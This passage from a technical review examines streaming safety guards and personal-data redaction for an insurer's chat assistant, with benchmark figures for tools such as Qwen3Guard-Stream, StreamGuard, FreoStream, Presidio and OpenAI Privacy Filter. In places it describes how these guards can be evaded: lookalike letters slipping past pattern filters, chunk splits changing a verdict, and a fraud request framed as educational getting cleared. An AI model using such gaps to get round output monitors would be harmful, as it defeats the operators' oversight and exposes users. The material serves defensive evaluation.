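Frost's worked example forbids replies that contain both "color" and "shape". The patterns match only whole words, so "colors" doesn't count as "color".

| Chunk | Text so far | "color" | "shape" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Provisional match | No match | Release |
| "s" and a space | colors | No match | No match | Release |
| "color" and a space | colors color | Stable match | No match | Release |
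| "shape" | colors color shape | Stable match | Provisional match | Withhold |

The match in the first row is provisional because the text so far ends with "color", which the next chunk turns into "colors". In the third row a space follows the word, so later text can't undo the match. If the filter recorded every match permanently, it would later block a reply containing only "colors" and "shape". Ignoring provisional matches would also fail, because the filter would release the last chunk, and if the reply ended there, the reader would see the forbidden combination.

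Frost's filter avoids rereading the text by turning each pattern into an automaton, a set of states that record how much of the pattern has matched so far. Each new character updates the states. At the end of a chunk, the filter uses a copy of the states to check whether the pattern would match if the text stopped there. It uses the result for the current decision but stores it only if later text can't change it. Keeping only the last few hundred characters would not be enough, because a pattern may allow any amount of text between its first and last words.

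Frost proves that this filter makes the same decision at every chunk, up to and including the first block, as a simpler filter that rescans the whole reply whenever a chunk arrives. This holds for any policy in the permitted pattern language, any text and any way of cutting it into chunks. The proof is by induction. Both filters start with no matches, and each character changes the stored states just as a fresh search would, so both find the same combinations complete and withhold the same chunk.

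The two filters agree on any given split of the text, but both can decide differently when the split changes, and the theorem does not rule this out. In the last row, the model might have been about to write "shapes", which the policy permits. The filter would have released "shapes" if it had arrived in one piece. This example shows that Frost goes too far in writing that the design makes the way an upstream system splits the text irrelevant to the decision. An operator could avoid the problem by holding back the last word of each chunk until the next character arrives, which would add a short delay.

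The theorem also does not show that the policy catches harmful text. Frost presents the filter as a narrow backstop, with only four families of rules in production. The filter misses text in which a letter from another alphabet replaces a similar-looking English one. Withholding the chunk that completes a pattern also doesn't take back the earlier chunks, so if the pattern describes an account number, the reader may already have all but the last digits.

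Frost tested the software on 101,653 cases. Most came from 10,000 generated texts, each cut at random in ten ways. The others came from 37 texts that should trigger a block, which Frost tried whole and cut in two at every possible position. In every case, separate Python and TypeScript versions gave the same result as the rescanning filter. Frost founded the company that develops Bee. Nobody outside the company had repeated the tests when the paper appeared, though others can try with a public version of the software and a sample policy.

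Avoiding rescanning saves time, and how much depends on the size of the chunks. Frost timed both methods in Python on a harmless text of 16,384 characters.

| Characters per chunk | Frost's filter | Rescanning with Python's own pattern matcher |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

With chunks of 8 characters, rescanning reads the opening of the text about two thousand times and processes about 16.8 million characters in total. With chunks of 512, it processes about 270,000 characters and is faster than Frost's method, because Python's matcher takes much less time per character. A service that handles many streams in small chunks would benefit from Frost's method. The insurer could probably rescan, because even the slowest time is under a second of computing for a reply that would take the model about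 two minutes to write at 40 tokens a second.

### Learned guards for unfinished text

Because patterns miss paraphrases, the insurer also needs a guard that classifies text by its meaning. A guard trained on complete replies may not work on fragments. The whole-reply version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 95.3% on complete replies, but when Yu and colleagues ran it after each sentence of their test conversations, it wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless replies.

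Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless fragment in 200, and its errors were independent, it would stop about 8% of harmless replies with 16 checks per reply and 55% with 160. Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, since the guard reads almost the same text each time, but a token-level guard still needs some protection against isolated false alarms.

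In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-level version of the guard. A small classifier on the guard's last layer labels each token as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the guard acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. To find where a violation begins in a training example, they had several language models continue the reply from each point. They counted a token as the start if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model, reading only the text up to that token, also judged it unsafe.

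People then marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. Replies that include the model's written reasoning were harder. The guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of 569 such replies. Across the standard tests, its F1 score was about two points lower than that of the version that reads the whole reply. Because the guard requires two flags, the first flagged token reaches the reader before the second confirms it, unless the display runs at least one token behind.

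StreamGuard, the guard that Kavumba and colleagues built, estimates where a reply is heading. To make its training data, they took an unfinished reply, had four language models write four continuations each, and scored the 16 completed replies for harm between 0 and 1. The target is the average score,

V = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

Suppose the assistant has written "Go ahead and order the floor, and we will". If 12 of the 16 continuations promised payment and scored 1, and the other four scored 0, the target would be their average, 0.75. The guard learns to predict this number from the fragment alone, so it doesn't need to write continuations when in use.

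Kavumba and colleagues tested it on the same 813 unsafe replies. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. They measured false alarms on a separate set of harmless replies, from a test called XSTest, that share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones. All the guards in the table have 8 billion parameters.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
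|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, trained on the average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, counting "controversial" as unsafe | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

With the average score, StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 replies and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64, at almost the same false alarm rate. A flag at the end of the unsafe sentence counts as "on time", but it protects the reader only if the system has held that sentence back.

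The forecast also depends on which models generate the continuations. The share of timely flags was 93.8% when Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B, and 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5 7B. An insurer's assistant, with its own system prompt, may continue a sentence differently from these models.

Yu and colleagues developed SentGuard, which checks the reply at the end of each sentence and releases only the sentences that pass. They trained it on StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 full and partial conversations covering eight categories of harm, with extra examples from around the point where a reply first becomes unsafe. On one public test, SentGuard caught 61% of unsafe replies within two sentences when trained only on complete replies, and 89% when trained on both complete and partial ones.

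Averaged over five tests, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones, though false alarms reached 15.2% on one test. The 90.5% figure can't be compared with StreamGuard's 92.6% because it measures how soon after the start of the reply the guard reacts, not whether the flag comes before or after the unsafe sentence.

Checking each sentence as it is completed suits the insurer's rule, because a promise usually takes a whole sentence to make. These guards were trained only on general categories of harm, so the insurer would instead use one that takes the insurer's written policy as input. It would test that guard on unfinished replies before running it after each sentence.

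### Harmless replies that look bad halfway through

A guard that stops text early will sometimes stop a reply that would have been safe. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply about preventing overdoses, which a streaming guard may cut off at "overdose" in "how to overdose".

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Stream and another token-level guard on 300 replies in which people had marked the unsafe words. Both guards tended to stop the text before the first marked word, and Fang and colleagues suspect that they react to isolated keywords. Kavumba and colleagues' test would count these early stops as timely. Stopping early does little damage when a reply does become unsafe, but a guard that reacts to keywords will also stop harmless replies. Fang and colleagues' guard, which monitors features inside a guard model trained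 on whole replies, stopped closer to the marked words. Probes can also work during generation, but they need access to the activations of the model writing the reply.

FreoStream blocks a reply only if two checkers both label it unsafe. A token-level guard monitors the stream, and when it flags something, a second checker predicts a summary of what is likely to follow, reasons about the reply as a whole and labels it safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o's replies to sensitive but harmless questions, and on replies that attackers had obtained by disguising harmful requests.

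| System | Harmless replies wrongly blocked | Harmful replies let through |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion parameters | 28.37% | 17.18% |
| FreoStream | 7.20% | 12.51% |
| FreoStream without the second checker | 28.71% | 12.03% |

The second checker accounts for nearly all of the fall in wrongly blocked replies, and it only slightly increases the number of harmful replies that get through. The improvement in the last column comes from further training of the first guard. Wang and colleagues chose questions that tend to provoke false alarms, so the 28% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but the two systems can still be compared because both were tested on the same questions. With replies from DeepSeek-R1, another language model, the share wrongly blocked fell from 19.38% to 9.37%.

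One of their examples shows the risk of a more lenient verdict. A user asks for a step-by-step guide to an imaginary fraud, saying it is for educational purposes. The first guard flags the reply midway, and the second checker clears it because of the educational framing. That decision may be right, but a real fraudster could frame the request the same way.

The second checker also takes time, since it may write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning while the assistant continues its reply. If the system shows the new text immediately, the reader sees a genuine violation before the checker has finished. If the system holds the text back, the reader waits, and streaming loses some of its advantage.

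### Interrupting a reply the reader has partly seen

Suppose the insurer's assistant starts to write "We will pay for the floor only if a claims handler approves your claim," which the insurer permits. A token-level guard that needs two flags might stop it after "We will pay for the", leaving the customer with a promise without its condition, which is close to a reply the insurer forbids. A sentence buffer avoids this error because the guard checks the whole sentence before the customer sees any of it, but it doesn't help when the condition comes in the next sentence.

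A buffer also lets the system retry flagged text instead of stopping. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with a method called CARE, which keeps a 40-token buffer. When the guard flags the text, the system goes back to an earlier point, prompts the model to reconsider and lets it try again, up to five times. Unlike PLLuM's Guard, this system can repair a reply while holding back only the most recent part.

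They tested this with Qwen3-4B on prompts designed to get round its training. The share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and a language model grader also rated their quality higher. The average extra wait was about 70 tokens, or 1.75 seconds at 40 tokens a second. When the model reasoned in writing first, the share of safe replies rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, and the extra wait was 101 tokens. Rollback can replace only text still in the buffer, so if the guard flags a promise three sentences late, when the customer has already seen it, the insurer has to send a correction.

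## How is sensitive data found and removed?

A name or an account number takes up particular characters in a text, so software can remove it and release the rest. A detector marks where each sensitive item starts and ends, and another program then deletes or replaces the marked text. Detection is the harder step, because the software has to distinguish a bank account number from a parcel number, and the name Rose from the flower.

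### Patterns and checksums

Payment card numbers are among the easiest sensitive data to find, because issuers build a check into them. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, which documents a detector in its Purview data-protection service, defines a card number as 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. The invented number 4532 0151 1283 0366 gives a total of 50, so the detector flags it. A random 16-digit parcel number has only a one in ten chance of passing.

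The test can also let real data through. If a customer mistypes one digit, the number fails the test, and the detector leaves it in the text, including the fifteen correct digits. Microsoft also exempts the numbers that banks reserve for testing, so the filter won't detect them if a developer uses one to try it out.

International bank account numbers have a stricter check. Microsoft's *International banking account number (IBAN)* describes a two-letter country code, two check digits and up to 30 more characters. A random string in this format passes the standard check-digit calculation about one time in 97.

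Many other numbers have no check. Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft engineers built to find and replace personal data, relies on patterns and nearby words for these. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* describes a US bank account number as any run of 8 to 17 digits, which would also fit many insurers' claim numbers.

Microsoft's *Example 6* shows how Presidio uses nearby words to identify US postal codes. The pattern matches any five digits, so the developer gives it a confidence score of only 0.01. If the word "zip" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35 and then raises the total to 0.4, the minimum for a match supported by a nearby word. NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration* gives a default threshold of 0.2 for NeMo Guardrails, which can run Presidio as one of its checks. With this recogniser, the guardrail would ignore "90210" on its own but remove it from "My zip code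 is 90210".

NVIDIA also shows a configuration with a threshold of 0.6, which reduces false alarms. At that setting, the postal code would go undetected even with "zip" beside it. The scores in this example are weights that a developer chose, not calibrated probabilities.

### Names, and how Presidio combines methods

Named-entity recognition can find names, which have no fixed format and can't all be listed. It uses a model trained on labelled text to mark people, places and organisations, partly by the words around them. In "Novak called about the leak", the verb suggests that Novak is a person, even if the model never saw the name in training.

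Microsoft's Presidio combines a language-processing model with patterns. *Presidio Analyzer* describes how the model, which comes from the open-source library spaCy by default, splits the text into words, finds their dictionary forms and marks names. A set of recognisers then searches the text, each for its own kinds of data, using patterns, a model or both. Each match has a type, a start position, an end position and a score, which a separate module may raise if it finds a nearby word that supports the match.

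Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* explains how the replacement module handles overlapping matches. If two recognisers mark exactly the same text, the module uses the match with the higher score. If one match lies inside another, it uses the longer one, even when that match has a lower score, so it replaces "Inigo Montoya" rather than just "Inigo". If matches only partly overlap, it replaces both, so "I'm George Washington Square Park" becomes "I'm" followed by a placeholder for a person and one for a place.

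Presidio can also use a language model as a recogniser. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer package* supports models that run on the operator's own machine or in the cloud. The cloud option sends the unredacted text to another service, so it is unsuitable if the insurer wants to keep names away from outside providers.

### Patterns, Presidio and hybrids compared

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs for redacting text. The researchers, who work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup in India, generated 100 short résumés containing 900 personal values to remove and 600 business terms to keep. All four used patterns to find street addresses, postal codes and dates of birth, and a rule to remove the name of the person the system already knows it is dealing with.

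| Design | Personal values removed | Median time per résumé | Loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms | 5,021 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms | 1,417 ms |
| spaCy for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms | 1,699 ms |

The patterns missed exactly 100 values, which were the names of people the applicants gave as references. The system didn't know these names in advance, and they have no format for a pattern to match. The insurer has the same problem with the neighbour.

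The three scores of 100% are less informative. Every résumé had the same layout, and the 100 reference names came from a list of only five, so the test shows that spaCy can recognise those five. All four designs also kept every business term, but the model-based ones needed a list of words that the redactor must never treat as names. The researchers added it because spaCy had marked "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. Yashwant and colleagues expect all the designs to miss some items in messier text.

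The timings are more useful. Even Presidio added only 0.41% to the time of a language model call, which took a median of 9,120 milliseconds. Calling spaCy directly was faster because it skips grammatical analysis that name detection doesn't need. Loading time matters mainly for a service that starts afresh for each burst of traffic. The test exaggerates Presidio's disadvantage there because Presidio ran first and left files in memory for the other two.

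The share of sensitive data that patterns can find depends on the text. In *SurrogateShield*, Jathanna (2026) measured how much each stage of a detector contributed on 1,060 synthetic chatbot queries. Patterns alone found only 48.7% of the personal values, because many were names, places or organisations. Adding spaCy raised the share to 95.1%, and a second name recogniser, which mainly rechecks doubtful cases, raised it to 96.6%. Jathanna chose the confidence thresholds using the same dataset, so these figures are probably optimistic.

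The rule about known people may help the insurer more than a better model would. The insurer's software has the name of the person logged in, so it can set the redactor to keep that name and remove any others. It also has the name of the neighbour the handler's note is about, so it can search the reply for that exact name.

### OpenAI Privacy Filter

A token classifier is a single model that labels every token in a text. OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model of this kind, in April 2026. It covers eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None covers a medical condition or the history of a claim.

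According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI first trained a small language model to predict the next token, then replaced its output layer with one that scores privacy labels. It also changed the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on others, so that a token can draw on the text both before and after it. The finished model has 1.5 billion parameters, uses about 50 million of them for any one token, and can run on a laptop. It can label up to 128,000 tokens in one pass, whereas a guard that writes out its answer needs a pass for each token it writes.

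Each category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of an item, and for an item that is a single token. With one more label for ordinary text, or background, there are 33. Suppose the assistant writes "Your neighbour Anna Novak in flat 12 reported the leak." If each word is one token, the category definitions call for these labels:

| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Your, neighbour | Background |
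| Anna | Beginning of a person's name |
| Novak | End of a person's name |
| in | Background |
| flat | Beginning of an address |
| 12 | End of an address |
| reported, the, leak | Background |

The redacted sentence would read "Your neighbour [PRIVATE_PERSON] in [PRIVATE_ADDRESS] reported the leak."

The model gives every token a score for each of the 33 labels. Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token can produce a sequence that makes no sense. The scores below are invented.

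| Token | Background | Beginning of name | End of name | Single-token name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.2 |
| Novak | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The highest-scoring labels are "beginning" for "Anna" and "background" for "Novak", which would mean that a name begins and never ends. The decoder excludes sequences like this and selects the valid one with the highest total. "Beginning, end" scores 3.0 + 1.9 = 4.9. "Single, background" scores 4.2 and would leave the surname in the reply. The decoder therefore selects "beginning, end" and removes the full name.

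A ten-token sentence has more than a quadrillion possible label sequences. The Viterbi algorithm avoids checking them all by moving through the text one token at a time and keeping only the best sequence so far that ends in each label. This takes about ten thousand comparisons for ten tokens and still finds the best valid sequence.

### Tuning the decoder

An operator can adjust six numbers, called transition biases, without retraining the model. According to *Interface*, part of Software Mansion's documentation for software that runs Privacy Filter, the decoder adds a bias to a label sequence's total score whenever the sequence makes the corresponding move from one label to the next. One bias applies to moves from background, the label for ordinary text, to background. Raising it makes the decoder more likely to keep labeling text as background, which reduces false alarms.

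In the sentence "We spoke to Novak about the leak", "Novak" might score 2.0 as background and 1.6 as a single-token name. With every bias at zero, the decoder treats it as background and leaves the name in the text. If the operator sets the background bias to −0.3, the background sequence loses 0.3 on the transition into "Novak" and another 0.3 on the transition out, so its score drops to 1.4. The name score of 1.6 is now higher, so the decoder removes the name.

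The same setting would remove "Bosch" from "the hose on the Bosch had split" if its scores were similar. The insurer might accept some damaged sentences in a reply about someone else's claim, but it would probably want fewer deletions in an explanation of a contract.

An example email in OpenAI's announcement of the model shows over-redaction. The email contains a product launch date and a project file number, along with the sender's name and contact details. The redacted version replaces the launch date with a placeholder for a private date, and the file number with one for an account number. The model card defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, so the launch date should have stayed. If an insurer sent a customer the message "a claims handler will visit on [PRIVATE_DATE]", the customer would probably call to ask for the date.

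### OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter

On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six European languages, Privacy Filter had a token-level precision of 0.940, recall of 0.980 and F1 of 0.960. Its F1 for whole items was lower, at 0.926, because it sometimes marked only part of an item or too much text.

OpenAI also reports a corrected F1 of 0.974. Its reviewers found that the benchmark's labels had missed many real items, so they stopped counting those items as false alarms when Privacy Filter flagged them. A language model made these decisions, and people agreed with all 100 that they checked. The correction seems reasonable, but it covers only text that Privacy Filter flagged, so an item that both the labels and Privacy Filter missed would still not count as an error.

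Credentials in computer code were harder to identify. Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the tokens in real passwords and keys, but its precision was 0.747, so about one in four of the tokens it flagged was harmless. Code contains many random-looking strings that aren't secret. These false alarms matter more for the insurer's technical logs than for its chat replies.

OpenAI then tested how much the model depends on context, using about 1,200 synthetic examples in each of three forms. In the first, the words identifying the item came before it, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". In the second they came after it, and in the third they were absent. The table shows recall for each form.

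| Kind of data | No clue | Clue after | Clue before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 0.885 | 0.955 | 0.994 |
| Account number | 0.797 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.574 | 0.919 |
| Password or key | 0.361 | 0.416 | 0.708 |
| Address | 0.214 | 0.368 | 0.414 |
| All eight categories | 0.584 | 0.705 | 0.863 |

The figures for phone numbers matter for chat because a customer who is asked for a phone number may reply with only the digits. A filter that receives only that reply has no clue that the digits are a phone number. Sending it the question as well would probably help a good deal. Addresses remain a problem even with a clue, so the insurer would do better to also check messages for addresses it has on record.

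Clues help less when they are far from the sensitive data. In another test, the user said early in a conversation that "marigold" would mean an account number, and gave the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. OpenAI suggests that the training data contained too few such examples, but the model's structure also limits how far away a useful clue can be. In each layer, a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side. If all eight layers work this way, a clue more than 1,024 tokens away can't affect a token's label, even though the model can label a document of 128,000 tokens in one pass.

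Unusual formatting made the model both miss sensitive items and flag harmless text. Recall was 0.631 when extra spaces broke up an item and 0.674 when people spelled out digits as words. Line breaks had less effect on recall, which was 0.812, but precision fell to 0.453, partly because the model labeled pieces of a split web address as names.

Recall also varied by language. With a clue before the item, it was 0.956 in English and between 0.715 and 0.821 in eleven other languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Japanese. The English figure appears to come from the same 1,181 examples as the 0.863 in the table, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, so the comparison between languages is more reliable than any single figure.

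### Teaching the model whose data to remove

Privacy Filter can't take a written policy as input. An organisation that wants different categories, or different boundaries between them, has to train the model further. OpenAI tried further training on SPY, a synthetic dataset of legal questions and medical consultations.

| Share of SPY's training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
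| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

Precision was low at first because Privacy Filter removed everyone's personal details, while SPY counts only the questioner's own as personal data. Further training therefore seems to have taught the model to distinguish the questioner's details from other people's. The insurer needs the opposite, to keep the customer's details and remove the neighbour's, but this result suggests that a model could learn that distinction from a modest number of examples. Synthetic examples tend to resemble one another, though, so real claims correspondence may require more examples.

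### What takes the data's place

Once the detector has marked an item, Presidio can delete it, replace it with its type, hide some of its characters, encrypt it, or turn it into a hash, a fixed code computed from the text. By default, it replaces the item with its type. The table shows what several methods do to a sentence in the handler's note, "Anna Novak told Tom Birch about the leak."

| Replacement | Result | Can the system restore the names? |
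|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "told about the leak." | No |
| Typed placeholder | "[PERSON] told [PERSON] about the leak." | No |
| Numbered placeholder | "[PERSON_1] told [PERSON_2] about the leak." | Yes, if it keeps a list |
| Invented substitute | "Clara Holt told Simon Grey about the leak." | Yes, if it keeps a list |
| Encrypted token | Two long strings of random-looking characters in place of the names | Yes, with the key |

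Deleting sensitive data leaves the least behind, but the sentence may stop making sense. A typed placeholder shows that a person was mentioned, but not whether it was the same person as before. Numbered placeholders solve this if the software assigns the numbers correctly. In the design that Yashwant and colleagues tested, "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" both become person 1, but "Andre" alone becomes person 2. A model processing the redacted résumé could therefore treat them as two people.

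Replacing personal data with invented substitutes keeps the text natural. Jathanna's SurrogateShield, which runs on the user's device, replaces each personal value it finds in a message with a false one of the same type. A name becomes another name, and a card number becomes another number that passes the Luhn test. The system stores each pair of real and false values in an encrypted file on the device and sends only the false values to the language model.

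When the reply arrives, the software restores the originals in three passes. It first searches for each substitute exactly as written, starting with the longest. It then searches for parts of any full name it didn't find, in case the model used only the first name. It skips names it has already restored, because a search for "Ashley" from "Ashley Wise" could also change "Ashley County". Finally, it looks for close misspellings.

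SurrogateShield also keeps two versions of the conversation. The user sees one with the real names, and the system sends the other, with substitutes in place of those names, along with each new message. If a system redacted only the latest message, it would resend all the earlier names every time the user wrote.

Jathanna compared substitutes with typed placeholders on 1,123 queries, using BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Queries with substitutes scored 94.85% and those with placeholders scored 81.59%. This difference is expected, because a substitute such as "Ashley Wise" resembles the original "Sarah Mitchell" more than "[PERSON]" does. Nobody measured whether substitutes also led to better answers from the language model.

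Jathanna also asked a language model to recover 196 original values. It recovered none from the messages with substitutes and three from those with placeholders. That difference is too small to show that substitutes are safer, though in principle they could be, because an attacker who sees a placeholder knows exactly where to guess.

The paper's claim that no personal data reached the language model in 1,124 queries depends on a lenient test, which counts a leak only if the complete original value appears in the outgoing message. For questions about nearby services, SurrogateShield moves a street address by only two to eight house numbers so that the answer stays useful. The test doesn't count this as a leak, even though the message still contains the correct street and a nearby house number.

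Substitutes also carry a risk, because the model may reason from a false fact. If the software replaces the date of a leak with an invented one, the model might tell the customer that the contract had not yet started. A placeholder would at least show that the date was missing. It is also harder to notice when the software fails to restore the original value. A customer who sees "[PERSON_1]" knows that something has gone wrong, but one who sees the substitute "Clara Holt" may believe that she handled the claim. The insurer could reasonably use substitutes for names and numbered placeholders for dates and amounts.

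Encryption needs no list, since anyone with the key can recover the name from the token itself. But a language model may miscopy a long random string, and then decryption can fail. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, has a module called *data_anonymizer* that uses Presidio and includes a reversible version, which keeps a list instead. With either method, anyone who holds the list or the key can recover the original data.

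### Before the model, before storage or before release

The same detector protects different people depending on when it runs. The table assumes that the insurer redacts at only one point.

| Redaction happens | The model's provider receives | The insurer's log contains | The customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Placeholders | Placeholders | Whatever the software restores |
| Before storage | Real names | Placeholders | Real names |
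| Before release | Real names | Real names, if it records the text before redaction | Placeholders |

Yashwant and colleagues recommend redacting text before the call to the model, so that the same cleaned text goes to the provider and the logs. This also prevents the model from repeating a redacted name, but it can't use the redacted data either. If the assistant tries to look up "[CLAIM_NUMBER_1]", the tool will find nothing unless the insurer's software restores the real number first.

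The insurer's software assigns the placeholders, so it has a record that person 1 is the customer and person 2 is the neighbour. It can then restore the customer's name in the reply and leave the neighbour's hidden. A filter that receives only the final text has to infer who each name belongs to.

Checking the input for sensitive data can also be too strict. NVIDIA's integration lets a developer run Presidio on the user's message, on retrieved documents or on the reply, and either detect sensitive data or mask it. If the developer chooses detection for user messages, the assistant refuses to answer any message that contains a kind of data the developer has listed. If phone numbers are on the list, the assistant would refuse to answer a customer who gives a number it asked for. Masking hides the number and lets the conversation continue.

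Sensitive data can be redacted before storage, either from the documents the assistant searches or from the logs it produces. OpenAI recommends Privacy Filter for both. If the insurer redacts its handlers' notes before adding them to the search index, the assistant will not retrieve the neighbour's name, but staff can still read the original notes in the claims system. Nobody is waiting for an answer at this stage, so the insurer can use a slow detector and have people check doubtful cases.

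Removing sensitive data from the logs limits who can read it later, but it can make a complaint harder to investigate. If the neighbour asks whether the assistant revealed her name, staff can't tell from a log where names have been deleted. Reversible tokens in place of the names would let an authorised member of staff find out.

Redaction before release is the last chance to protect the neighbour, and it works whether the name came from a document, an earlier message or the model's training. When the output is streamed, a sentence buffer lets the detector read the words on both sides of a name or number before the customer sees any of them. Without one, a redactor may release "Anna" before it has seen "Novak", which reveals half the name. It may also release a phone number before it has seen the words "is her number", and so miss a clue that raised Privacy Filter's recall from 0.318 to 0.574.

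## What does redaction leave exposed?

Suppose a detector finds each sensitive item in a document with probability 0.98, which is the recall Privacy Filter reached on its developer's main benchmark. If the document contains 20 items and the errors are independent, the chance that the detector finds them all is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about one document in three still contains something sensitive. With 5 items the chance of a clean document is 90%, and with 50 it is 36%. To clean 98% of 20-item documents completely, the detector would have to find 99.9% of the items. A chat reply that mentions one neighbour is therefore a much easier case than a whole claims file.

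### One miss is enough

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, counted leaks in 1,000 synthetic British documents, such as contracts, business letters and hospital discharge summaries, with about 26 sensitive values each. Privacy Filter found 95.7% of the identifiers, such as card and National Insurance numbers, and 84.4% of the names, addresses and organisations. Some part of a sensitive value remained visible in 96.8% of the documents, and a whole value in 81.1%. If the errors had been independent, about 94% of the documents would have had some part of a value visible.

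Much of this leakage involves organisations, for which Privacy Filter has no category. If we count only the kinds of data it covers, 33.0% of the documents leaked. Errors are seldom independent. For example, a detector that lacks a category fails in nearly every document where that category appears.

Beskorovainyi also built a rival tool, which left a whole value exposed in only 0.2% of the same documents, though Beskorovainyi developed it using documents from the same generator. Once the tool finds a name, it masks every other mention of that name in the document, a method simple enough for the insurer to copy. Another detector in the test would mask a full name in the body of a letter but miss it in the signature.

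Redacting real documents is no easier. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a police narrative without names, descriptions of skin colour or explicit mentions of race. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tried several redaction tools on 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions.

| Tool | Narratives with at least one name left |
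|---|---|
| No redaction | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, revised version | 2.1% |

The researchers developed bc2, which uses GPT-4.1, a large language model, to redact the narrative. They revised the model's instructions after studying its errors on this same sample, so the 2.1% is probably optimistic. They used another language model to find the missed names, and a sample of human labels to correct for that model's mistakes.

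A failure rate of 66.6% is closer to a recall of 0.98 than it seems, because a narrative fails if even one mention is missed. If each narrative mentions people 20 times, a detector that finds 94.7% of the mentions will still leave two-thirds of the narratives with at least one mention exposed.

OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is more likely to miss uncommon names, initials, and names that follow conventions rare in its training data. An insurer could therefore have a low average miss rate and still expose some groups of customers much more often than others.

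Chat contains informal spelling and bare numbers. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 online tutoring sessions that a platform had already redacted with a customised version of Presidio. The system had missed 159 names, about 11% of those in the corrected data. Their simulated examples suggest that lowercase spelling is one reason, since Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

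It also removed far too much. Of the 4,648 messages it redacted, 64.9% contained a wrong redaction, often because part of a sum looked like a driving licence or a course number. The counts are estimates because the platform couldn't share the original text. The researchers used a language model to infer from the surrounding messages what each redaction had hidden, and checked a sample of its output.

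Zhou and colleagues then replaced the real details with invented ones and compared detectors on the resulting text. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose language model, had a precision of 0.887 against Presidio's 0.254, but its recall was only slightly higher, at 0.760 against 0.747. Gemini therefore raised far fewer false alarms, but both detectors missed about a quarter of the personal data.

Scanned pages add another source of error. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested redaction on 500 images of business documents. Even the best systems left at least one name, contact detail or reference number exposed on 96.8% of the pages. This measure is strict, because it counts an item as exposed if the box over it fits too loosely or has the wrong label. But the better of the two text-recognition programs also failed to recover 14.6% of these items, so a text detector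 relying on its output could not mark them. The insurer would face this problem with every photographed invoice.

### Why the scores differ so much

Even the same model can get very different scores on the same dataset. On SPY, the legal and medical dataset, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.545 in its developer's test before any further training. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 benchmarks, reports 0.46. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) got 0.36 on the legal questions and 0.39 on the medical ones.

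The scoring method probably explains part of the gap. Zaratiana and colleagues counted a detection only if it had the right type and exactly the right start and end. If the answer key marks "Novak" and the detector removes "Mrs Novak", the result counts as one miss and one false alarm, although nothing has leaked. The recall they report for Privacy Filter, 0.640 on legal text and 0.671 on medical text, may therefore understate how much it hides.

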